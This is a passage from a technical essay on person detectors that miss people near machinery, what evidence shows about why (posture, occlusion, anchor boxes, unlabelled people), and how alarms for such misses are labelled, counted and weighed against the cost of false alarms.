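The image as a whole may give no warning either. On ordinary COCO photographs, novelty detectors performed close to chance at picking out images with a missed person. In *TRIM*, measuring each frame's distance from frames without a miss worked better, with an AUROC of 0.617. Laser scans with misses therefore seem somewhat unusual, though crowded streets could also explain this result.

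Unfamiliar conditions cause misses. *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (2026) reviews an experiment in which a version of Faster R-CNN was trained on one set of driving images and tested on another. Most of its errors were missed objects at the chosen threshold. In a second experiment it reviews, recalibrating a detector's scores improved their calibration in artificial fog, but the fog still made its boxes less accurate. The thresholds in both experiments came from images like the training images, so neither could guarantee a miss rate in the new conditions. Rahman and colleagues likewise found that the threshold they chose for Belgian traffic signs didn't suit German ones.

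A monitor that recognises fog would catch some of these misses. It wouldn't help with people whom the detector misses in good conditions, and Khoshkdahan and colleagues' results on posture suggest that there are many of them. They used annotated joints to sort pedestrians by the position of their legs and arms and by the direction they faced. One might expect unusual postures to cause the trouble. In fact, the detectors did worse on people who simply stood still. At a threshold of 0.25, the average miss rate was:

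- 6.8 percentage points higher for people with straight legs close together than for people with their legs apart or a knee bent
- 4.9 points higher for people with straight elbows than for people with a bent elbow
- 3.0 points higher for people seen from the side than from the front, and 6.3 points higher than from behind.

Someone standing upright with her arms at her sides has a narrow outline, perhaps similar to a post's, though the experiment doesn't test that explanation. Rarity can't be the whole reason, because straight elbows were about three times as common in the images as bent ones. When the researchers looked only at people more than 110 pixels tall, none of the differences changed direction, and the averages for posture changed by less than 1.5 points.

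Posture affected scores more than it affected whether the detector produced a box. For the larger YOLOv12 model, having the legs together raised the miss rate by 12.1 points at a threshold of 0.25, but by only 4.6 points when every box counted. So more than half of the gap comes from people the detector found but scored below 0.25, and a lower warning threshold could catch some of them.

The experiment has no category for kneeling. The technician's bent knees would put her in the group that the detectors found more easily, but that group consists mostly of people walking down a street. The results on hidden body parts apply better to her. When a hip, knee or ankle was hidden, the average miss rate at 0.25 was 21.1 points higher than when it was visible. The difference was 12.2 points for a shoulder, elbow or wrist, and 4.7 for the eyes, ears and nose. Somebody with a hidden ankle often has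 hidden knees and hips as well, so these figures don't isolate the effect of a single joint. But they suggest that a head and shoulder above a pedestal is among the worst views for a detector, even though a colleague would recognise her at once.

Older evidence supports this. *How Far are We from Solving Pedestrian Detection?* (2016) sorted 148 missed pedestrians by hand, at a threshold that allowed one false detection per ten images. Small and partly hidden people accounted for many of the misses, but people seen from the side and cyclists also got low scores, possibly because the training images contained too few of them. The paper found no apparent link between low scores and low contrast. A workshop monitor that checks only whether the picture is sharp and bright could therefore pass many of the images in which the detector misses someone.

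Sometimes a detector misses a person in full view for a single frame. Hosoya, Suganuma and Okatani (*Analysis and a Solution of Momentarily Missed Detection for Anchor-based Object Detectors*, 2019) looked for such cases in 73 videos, using two detectors of that time. They searched for frames in which an object's score dropped by at least 10% and ended below 0.6, although it was at least 0.5 in the frames before and after. This happened in a few percent of about 8,000 frames. The researchers could see a cause in 60% to 70% of the cases, such as motion blur or something passing in front of the object, but found no visible cause in another 20% to 30%.

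Hosoya and colleagues traced those unexplained drops to the anchors, the detectors' template boxes. As a person moves or grows larger in the image, the anchor that best fits her changes. Halfway between two neighbouring anchors, neither fits her well and both give her a lower score. The researchers confirmed this by enlarging and shrinking the image in steps of about 2%, or shifting it by 3 pixels at a time. In their examples, the score recovered as soon as the object moved away from the halfway point.

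The training method makes this worse. An anchor counts as a correct example if it overlaps an object by 0.501, but not by 0.499. Hosoya and colleagues replaced this sharp cutoff with a weight that rises smoothly between overlaps of 0.4 and 0.6, and most of the unexplained drops disappeared with no loss of overall accuracy.

A detector can therefore miss a person in a perfectly clear image, and no test of image quality would reveal it. But these misses are often not confident by the measure a warning threshold uses. Their definition includes some frames in which the score stays above 0.5, and a drop from 0.8 to 0.4 is easy to notice. The detector also finds the object again in the next frame, so a tracker can fill in the missing detection. Detectors without anchors may not have this weakness.

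Reflective clothing is another reason to worry about people in plain view, since it is meant to make the wearer easier to see. The US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety's 2025 tests of pedestrian braking with such clothing concern whole vehicles, not detector scores. When a car fails to brake, its detector may have given the pedestrian a score of 0.002, or a score of 0.45 that fell just below a threshold. The tracker may also have dropped her, or the braking software may have ignored a correct detection. These tests can show that a vehicle is dangerous to someone in a reflective jacket, but not whether the detector's score made the miss look confident. An engineer whose workers wear such jackets would have to record the scores herself.

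### Near people and distant people

Most of these figures combine people at every distance, but a robot arm can hurt only people close to it. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (Feifel, Franke and colleagues, 2025) separates nearby people from distant ones, and its results are the best evidence against the claim that dangerous misses are usually confident.

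They trained 44 pedestrian detectors, 11 from each of four designs, and tested them on the CityPersons street scenes. Using annotations of every pixel, they set aside people who were partly hidden by objects or other people. They then divided the clearly visible pedestrians into 348 near and 1,269 distant ones, using a height of 190 pixels in the image as the boundary. That height corresponds to a distance of about 22 metres, which is roughly how far a car travelling at 30 kilometres per hour needs to stop, with some allowance for processing time and a safety margin.

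With the score threshold at 0.01, 37 of the 44 detectors had a matching box on every near pedestrian. The other seven missed at most 0.29% of them, which is one pedestrian in 348, so each must have missed exactly one. The paper doesn't report whether all seven missed the same pedestrian. If they did, an ensemble of those seven would miss that pedestrian too, even at this threshold.

Seven misses among 44 detectors and 348 people is about one in 2,200. Feifel and colleagues also report miss rates at more usual settings, averaged over nine thresholds chosen to allow between 0.01 and 1 "ghost" detection per image, meaning a false box that isn't on or near any pedestrian. For near pedestrians, the average ranged from 1.6% to 2.8% across the four designs. So only about one in fifty of the near people missed at those thresholds had no box even at a score threshold of 0.01. This estimate is rough,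 since it compares an average over several thresholds with a count at one, but it is far below the 10% to 35% without a matching box in Khoshkdahan and colleagues' results.

The two experiments don't conflict. Khoshkdahan and colleagues included partly hidden people and people only 60 pixels tall, and they tested on cities and cameras that most of their detectors had not been trained on. Feifel and colleagues tested on scenes from the same collection as their training images. They also used the test scenes to choose the best version of each detector, which makes the results look better than they would on new scenes. With only 348 near pedestrians, a detector that missed none of them could still have a true miss rate of almost 1%.

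Recovering nearly everyone also meant accepting ghost detections. Feifel and colleagues looked for the highest threshold at which each detector missed the fewest near pedestrians it could. At that setting, even the best result was 0.48 ghost detections per image, or about five a second for a camera that takes ten images a second. The rate may be lower in a workshop, which has fewer things that resemble pedestrians than a street does. This threshold varied widely even between detectors of the same design that differed only in their random starting values, and a detector's benchmark score didn't predict how many ghosts it would produce at that setting.

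Distant pedestrians had higher miss rates, between 5.6% and 6.8% on the same average. This shows that detectors miss near people less often, but not whether they miss them with less confidence. A detector could miss very few people at close range but give those few scores close to zero, perhaps because they are the strangest cases, while most distant misses fall just short of the threshold. Neither experiment reports the scores of near and distant misses separately.

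"Often" is therefore too strong for near, unobstructed people, at least where the detector has trained on similar scenes. For pedestrians in general, the evidence indicates that a sizeable minority of misses can't be recovered by any score, and that a larger group have scores that are low by an unknown amount. The technician is both near and hidden, so it is unclear which group she belongs with.

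An engineer could settle the question for her own camera with a fairly simple measurement:

1. Set the detector to the threshold that the arm will use, and list every annotated person whom it misses.
2. For each of them, record the highest person score among the candidate boxes that overlap her by at least 0.5, before duplicate removal.
3. Record the highest score for boxes of the same size and position in images where somebody has confirmed that the place was empty.
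4. Compare the two sets of scores, separately for near and distant people, for visible and partly hidden ones, and for different postures.

The empty images matter because a low score has no fixed meaning. A missed technician who scores 0.05 behind the pedestal stands out if 99% of the empty images score below 0.01 there, but not if the pedestal itself often scores 0.05. A miss would count as confident when its score is no higher than the same place usually gets with nobody there. With a transformer detector, the engineer should also exclude boxes that could be duplicates of a colleague whom the detector has found.

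Collecting enough misses is the difficult part. If the detector misses 2% of the people near the arm, she needs about 5,000 annotated examples of people near it to get 100 misses, and the share of those misses that are confident would still be uncertain by up to 10 percentage points either way. Successive frames of the same kneeling technician hardly count as separate examples, so the 5,000 would have to come from many different people, places and days. Running a second and third detector on the same images would then take little extra work and would show whether they give the same people the same low scores.

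## How an alarm for a missed person can be labelled, counted and priced

An engineer who has collected a hundred misses can use them to test a monitor. The result depends on what she counts as a miss, what she counts as a false alarm and how common misses are in her test. Two studies can differ so much in these choices that their percentages aren't comparable.

### The score of a box that never existed

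A missed person has no score, which causes trouble even in offline analysis, where annotations show who was there. The error-analysis tool *TIDE* measures how much each kind of error matters by repairing every error of that kind and recalculating average precision. To do this, it sorts the detector's boxes by score and finds, at each correct box, the share of boxes so far that are correct. The tool can repair a false box by deleting it, but repairing a miss seems to require adding a box, which would need a score to be placed in the list.

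Suppose a detector has found two of four people. Its list starts with a correct box at 0.9, a false one at 0.8 and a correct one at 0.6, followed by 97 false boxes with scores near zero. Its average precision is 42%. The repair adds two boxes for the people it missed:

- With a score of 1, they go to the top of the list, and average precision rises to 95%.
- With a score of minus infinity, they go to the bottom, below the 97 false boxes, and average precision rises only to 44%. Without those 97 boxes it would rise to 85%.

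Giving a missed person a score of 1 assumes the detector would have been certain about them, which exaggerates the importance of misses. With a score of minus infinity, the importance of misses depends on how many low-scoring boxes the detector produces. *TIDE* also tried the average of the existing scores and a random draw from them, but the low-scoring boxes distorted these too. Two detectors, Mask R-CNN and RetinaNet, came out nearly equal when the repaired boxes scored 1 and very different under the other scores.

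*TIDE* therefore adds no box. It subtracts the missed objects from the number of true objects, so the example has two people instead of four and an average precision of 83%. This assumes that the detector would have been as precise on the people it missed as on those it found. The assumption is reasonable for comparing kinds of error, but probably optimistic, since missed people tend to be harder to detect. Because the method leaves the missed people out of the count, it also doesn't help an engineer set an alarm threshold for them.

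### Two definitions of a miss

Testing a monitor requires a yes-or-no label for each case. To set this label, Zimmermann and colleagues check whether every person has a box with an overlap of at least 0.5. Yatbaz and colleagues check whether every road user ahead of the car has a prediction of the same class within 3 metres.

Suppose the detector puts a box around the head and shoulder of the technician behind the pedestal. If the annotator's box covers her whole body, including the hidden part, the detector's box may cover only 30% of it. The overlap rule would then count her as missed, even though the arm stops, while the distance rule would count her as found. But the distance rule would also count her as found if the only box were on the coat, two metres from her. A controller that stops only for people within a metre of the arm might then ignore the box and keep the arm moving.

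Both rules give the same label to a badly placed box and to no box at all, so a monitor could score well by flagging badly placed boxes even if it fails to flag most silent misses. This matters because badly placed boxes accounted for about 40% of two detectors' misses on COCO.

*Checklist to Define the Identification of TP, FP, and FN Object Detections* (Hoss, 2023) describes a similar case on the road, where a detector draws a box around only the rear end of a truck. Common matching rules can count this as one miss and one false detection, although the rear end is the part the car behind has to avoid. A looser rule would fix this case but might pair boxes with unrelated objects. The choice of rule can also affect a monitor's measured performance. When Yatbaz and colleagues varied their distance limit from 1 to 4 metres, the AUROC rose as the limit became stricter, while the false-alarm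 rate at 95% recall hardly changed.

Hoss also asks whether a test should include people whom the sensor cannot see. If the technician is completely hidden behind the pedestal, a test of the whole safety system should count her, but a test of the detector alone arguably shouldn't, especially if the controller already treats the hidden space as occupied.

### People whom the annotators overlooked

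If the annotators and the detector both overlook somebody, an alarm for that person is correct but counts as false. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* suggests how many objects annotators leave out. For the paper, crowd workers searched the images of four benchmarks for every visible object, and at least 11 of them judged the class of each one. The object count rose from 36,781 to 51,487 in COCO's 5,000 validation images and from 39,597 to 63,348 in KITTI's street scenes.

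Most of the added objects would matter little to a robot. Many are tiny, and some lie in groups or areas that the original annotators deliberately left unlabelled. Counting only objects at least 40 pixels tall whose class the workers largely agreed on reduces the number missing from COCO from 16,219 to 2,685, or 7.3% of the original total, and the number missing from KITTI from 22,710 to 961, or 2.4%. Pedestrian labels may be worse than these averages suggest. *From Label Error Detection to Correction* (2025) reports that at least 18% of KITTI's original pedestrian annotations were missing or inaccurate. Its semi-automatic detection method missed up to 66% of these errors.

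Even a few missing annotations matter when the detector rarely misses people. Suppose that in 100,000 frames, the detector missed an annotated person in 100 frames and an unannotated person in another 100. A perfect monitor would raise 200 alarms, and the test would count half of them as false. It is quite plausible that annotators and detectors would miss the same people, because both tend to overlook people who are small or partly hidden. A monitor trained on the same labels would also learn not to raise alarms for them.

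For this reason, the most confident "errors" are worth rechecking. *TIDE* examined the 100 highest-scoring boxes that Mask R-CNN placed where COCO had no annotated object, and attributed about half to poor or ambiguous annotation (50 in the main text, 57 in a table). Some of the ambiguous cases depended on definitions, such as whether a mannequin or a reflection counts as a person.

*Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* found that better annotations changed detectors' results but left their ranking largely the same. If the same is true of monitors, a comparison of two monitors on the same images is more trustworthy than either one's false-alarm rate.

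### Frames, regions and events

A false-alarm rate is the number of false alarms divided by the number of cases without a miss. But nobody can list all the places where there is no person. Hoss points out that a list of objects represents absence only implicitly, so nobody can count correct silences from it. Researchers therefore choose a unit they can count, usually the frame.

The false-alarm figure for the same hour of video depends on whether alarms are counted by frame, by region or by stop. Suppose the hour has 36,000 frames and no misses, and a monitor raises an alarm on 1,800 of them. Its false-alarm rate is 5% of frames. If the monitor checks 100 regions per frame and each alarm concerns one region, the rate is 0.05% of regions. If the alarms come in runs of ten frames and each run stops the arm once, the arm stops 180 times.

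It makes sense to report a catch rate per person, because missed people can be counted, but not a false-alarm rate per person. Zimmermann and colleagues set their alarm threshold by images and report recall by people, so an image with ten missed people counts once towards the number of unsafe images and ten times towards recall.

Counting frames also ignores how long a miss lasts. At ten frames a second, twenty single-frame misses count the same as one two-second miss. Someone walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 16 centimetres during each short miss and 3.2 metres during the long one. Hoss allows that testers may forgive a single missed frame if somebody can prove that it doesn't affect the task. The nuScenes tracking benchmark for driving scenes counts every missed frame, but it also measures the longest gap in each track and how long a system takes to first detect an object.

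The same applies to the monitor. If it waits one second before raising an alarm, it catches half the frames of a two-second miss, but by then the person has walked 1.6 metres. Yatbaz and colleagues' annotated frames are half a second apart, so most misses of a tenth of a second would fall between them. Hoss notes that tests may date a system's output to the moment the sensor recorded the data, which hides any processing delay.

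### Weights for distance and collision course

Some researchers want to count a miss more heavily when the missed object is dangerous. Ceccarelli and Montecchi (2023), in *Evaluating Object (Mis)Detection From a Safety and Reliability Perspective*, calculate a weight for each object around a car from three quantities: its distance d, the closest distance r it will reach if both keep their present course and speed, and the time t until then. Each quantity has a limit beyond which it no longer adds weight. For distance, with limit D, the partial weight is

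κ_d = max(0, 1 − d²/D²).

The partial weights κ_r and κ_t have the same form, with limits R and T. The total weight is

κ = 1 − (1 − κ_d)(1 − κ_r)(1 − κ_t),

so one high partial weight is enough to make the total high.

In the workshop, let the limits be 10 metres, 5 metres and 10 seconds. A colleague 8 metres from the arm, who will pass within 3 metres of it in 5 seconds, gets partial weights of 0.36, 0.64 and 0.75, and a total weight of 0.94. The technician kneels motionless 2 metres from the arm. Ceccarelli and Montecchi set κ_r and κ_t to zero when there is no relative movement, so her total weight is κ_d, or 0.96. If she knelt 8 metres away, it would be 0.36.

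Their safety-weighted recall replaces the usual count of objects with these weights:

R_S = Σ κ′(found) / (Σ κ(found) + Σ κ(missed)),

where κ is the true weight, κ′ is the weight calculated from the detector's own estimates, and any result above 1 counts as 1.

Weighting makes sense because a detector can usually miss someone standing on a distant pavement without endangering them, so one that misses only such people is safer than one that misses the same number directly ahead. But the weights can hide failures. Suppose the detector finds a person with a true weight of 0.5 but overestimates the weight as 0.9, and misses another person with a weight of 0.4. The formula gives 0.9 / (0.5 + 0.4) = 1, a perfect score despite the miss.

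Someone could also choose the limits to get a favourable result. Ceccarelli and Montecchi tested nine detectors on cars in nuScenes with 1,500 combinations of limits. With the strictest rule for matching boxes, 567 combinations ranked the detectors differently from ordinary average precision, and with the loosest rule 1,425 did. The weighted version of average precision was also generally higher than the ordinary one, because distant objects, which are harder to detect, counted for less. Ceccarelli and Montecchi say that the intended application should determine the limits, which is sound advice if the limits are fixed before anyone sees the results.

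Leaving people out of a score gives them a weight of zero. The usual "reasonable" subset of the CityPersons street scenes includes only pedestrians who are at least 50 pixels tall and at least 65% visible. Feifel and colleagues show that this excludes some people directly in front of the car. It would also exclude the technician, since only her head and one shoulder are visible. Hoss gives the example of a pedestrian outside the tested area who is running towards the junction. He also cites a comparison in which ordinary counts of hits and misses predicted driving performance best. It is therefore safer to add weighted scores to the plain count than to replace it with them.

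### One right alarm in fifty

Suppose that the detector misses somebody in 1 frame out of 1,000, and that a monitor catches 95% of these frames with a false-alarm rate of 5%. In 100,000 frames, the results are:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Frames with a miss | 95 | 5 |
| Frames without a miss | 4,995 | 94,905 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms are right, or 1.9%. At ten frames a second, there is a false alarm about every two seconds. In general, if a share π of frames contains a miss, the monitor catches a share c of them and its false-alarm rate is f, the share of right alarms is

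πc / (πc + (1 − π)f).

In this example, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to below 0.1% for half of the alarms to be correct. Yet the monitor is already much better than the one in *TRIM*, which raised false alarms on about three quarters of the frames without a miss when it caught 95% of failures.

Test collections usually contain a far higher proportion of failures than a well-adjusted workshop camera would produce. If 15.25% of frames were failures, as in Yatbaz and colleagues' test, 77% of the example monitor's alarms would be correct instead of 1.9%, with the same catch rate and false-alarm rate. AUROC does not reflect this difference, because it compares failures with non-failures regardless of how many there are of each.

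Whether 4,995 false alarms are too many depends on what they cost. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, propose three measures for this. Each is an average over the test cases, and the engineer must first decide how to score safety and useful work:

- Safety Gain = safety with the monitor − safety without it
- Residual Hazard = safety with a perfect detector − safety with the monitor
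- Availability Cost = work done without the monitor − work done with it.

In the simplest scoring, a frame gets 0 for safety if it contains a miss without an alarm and 1 otherwise. It gets 0 for work if it contains a false alarm and 1 otherwise. The example has a Safety Gain of 0.00095, a Residual Hazard of 0.00005 and an Availability Cost of about 0.05. False alarms interrupt 53 frames of work for every frame in which the monitor catches a miss. That may be worthwhile if a miss could injure someone and each false alarm stops the arm for only a tenth of a second.

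But an arm can't slow down and speed up again within a tenth of a second. If each alarm slows it for two seconds and false alarms occur independently, it runs at full speed only when the last 20 frames had no alarms, which is 36% of the time. The Availability Cost rises to 0.64, or about 675 frames of work for every missed frame caught. An arm that always ran slowly would have an Availability Cost of 1 and wouldn't need a monitor.

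Monitors can substantially reduce a system's availability even where errors are common. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) applies these measures to a system that lands aircraft by camera, whose detector made errors on about 20% of images. Three monitors together correctly rejected about half of the sources of error, with an Availability Cost of about 0.3. Guerin and colleagues warn that such results hold only for the detector and setting tested. The survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) recommends evaluating a monitor within the whole system. In a simulator, engineers can run the same scenarios with and without the monitor, then count the dangerous events it prevented and the times it intervened unnecessarily.

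### Several alarms in a row

Ignoring alarms that last only a frame or two can reduce false alarms. How well this works depends on whether the monitor's errors persist from one frame to the next. The table shows the number of separate false alarms in the same 100,000 frames, counting an unbroken run as one. The last column assumes that a false alarm has a 90% chance of continuing in the next frame. The false-alarm rate per frame is 5% in both columns.

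| The arm slows after | Errors independent between frames | Errors persist |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm | about 4,750, one every 2 seconds | about 500, one every 20 seconds |
| Three alarms in a row | about 12, one every 14 minutes | about 405, one every 25 seconds |

Requiring three alarms in a row removes nearly all the false ones if errors are independent, but only about a fifth if they persist. Persistence is the more realistic assumption for a fixed camera, since the coat stays on its hook. With persistent errors, the engineer would have to require about 36 alarms in a row to get down to 12 false ones. The arm would then react three and a half seconds late, and a person can walk 5.6 metres in that time.

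Requiring three alarms in a row also affects which misses the monitor can catch. It will catch none if the 100 frames with a miss are 100 separate one-frame misses. If they are five two-second misses and the monitor's errors are independent, it will almost certainly catch all five, with a delay of at least 0.2 seconds. About 29% of its alarms would be right in that case if there were 12 false alarms, but only 1.2% if there were 405, which is hardly better than the 1.0% for 500 false alarms without the rule.

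The monitor's failures to raise an alarm can also persist across frames. A monitor that catches 95% of missed frames may overlook only single frames scattered among many misses, and an alarm on the next frame will usually correct the error. Another monitor with the same per-frame catch rate may stay silent throughout one long miss, for instance the whole time the technician is behind the pedestal.

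### The minimum a study should report

When Hoss applied his checklist to an earlier experiment of his own, he had to mark several details as "not published". For a miss alarm, another engineer needs at least the following:

1. The detector, its score threshold and the rule for matching boxes, with separate counts for misses that left a badly placed or wrongly classified box and misses that left nothing.
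2. The people included in the test, by size, distance and visibility, with the unweighted number of misses beside any weighted score.
3. An estimate of how many people the annotators overlooked. Someone should re-check the false alarms and a random sample of frames without an alarm, because checking only the alarms would correct the labels mostly in the monitor's favour.
4. The four counts of frames with and without a miss and with and without an alarm, at a threshold chosen on other data. Frames with nobody in them need their own false-alarm count.
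5. The number and length of separate misses, the delay before each alarm, and the number of false alarms per hour.
6. What the machine does after an alarm, and how long it takes to return to normal.

An engineer can use the four counts to recalculate the share of alarms that would be correct at her own site, if the catch rate and false-alarm rate are the same there. If her detector misses someone in only 1 frame out of 10,000, about 0.2% of the example monitor's alarms would be correct.
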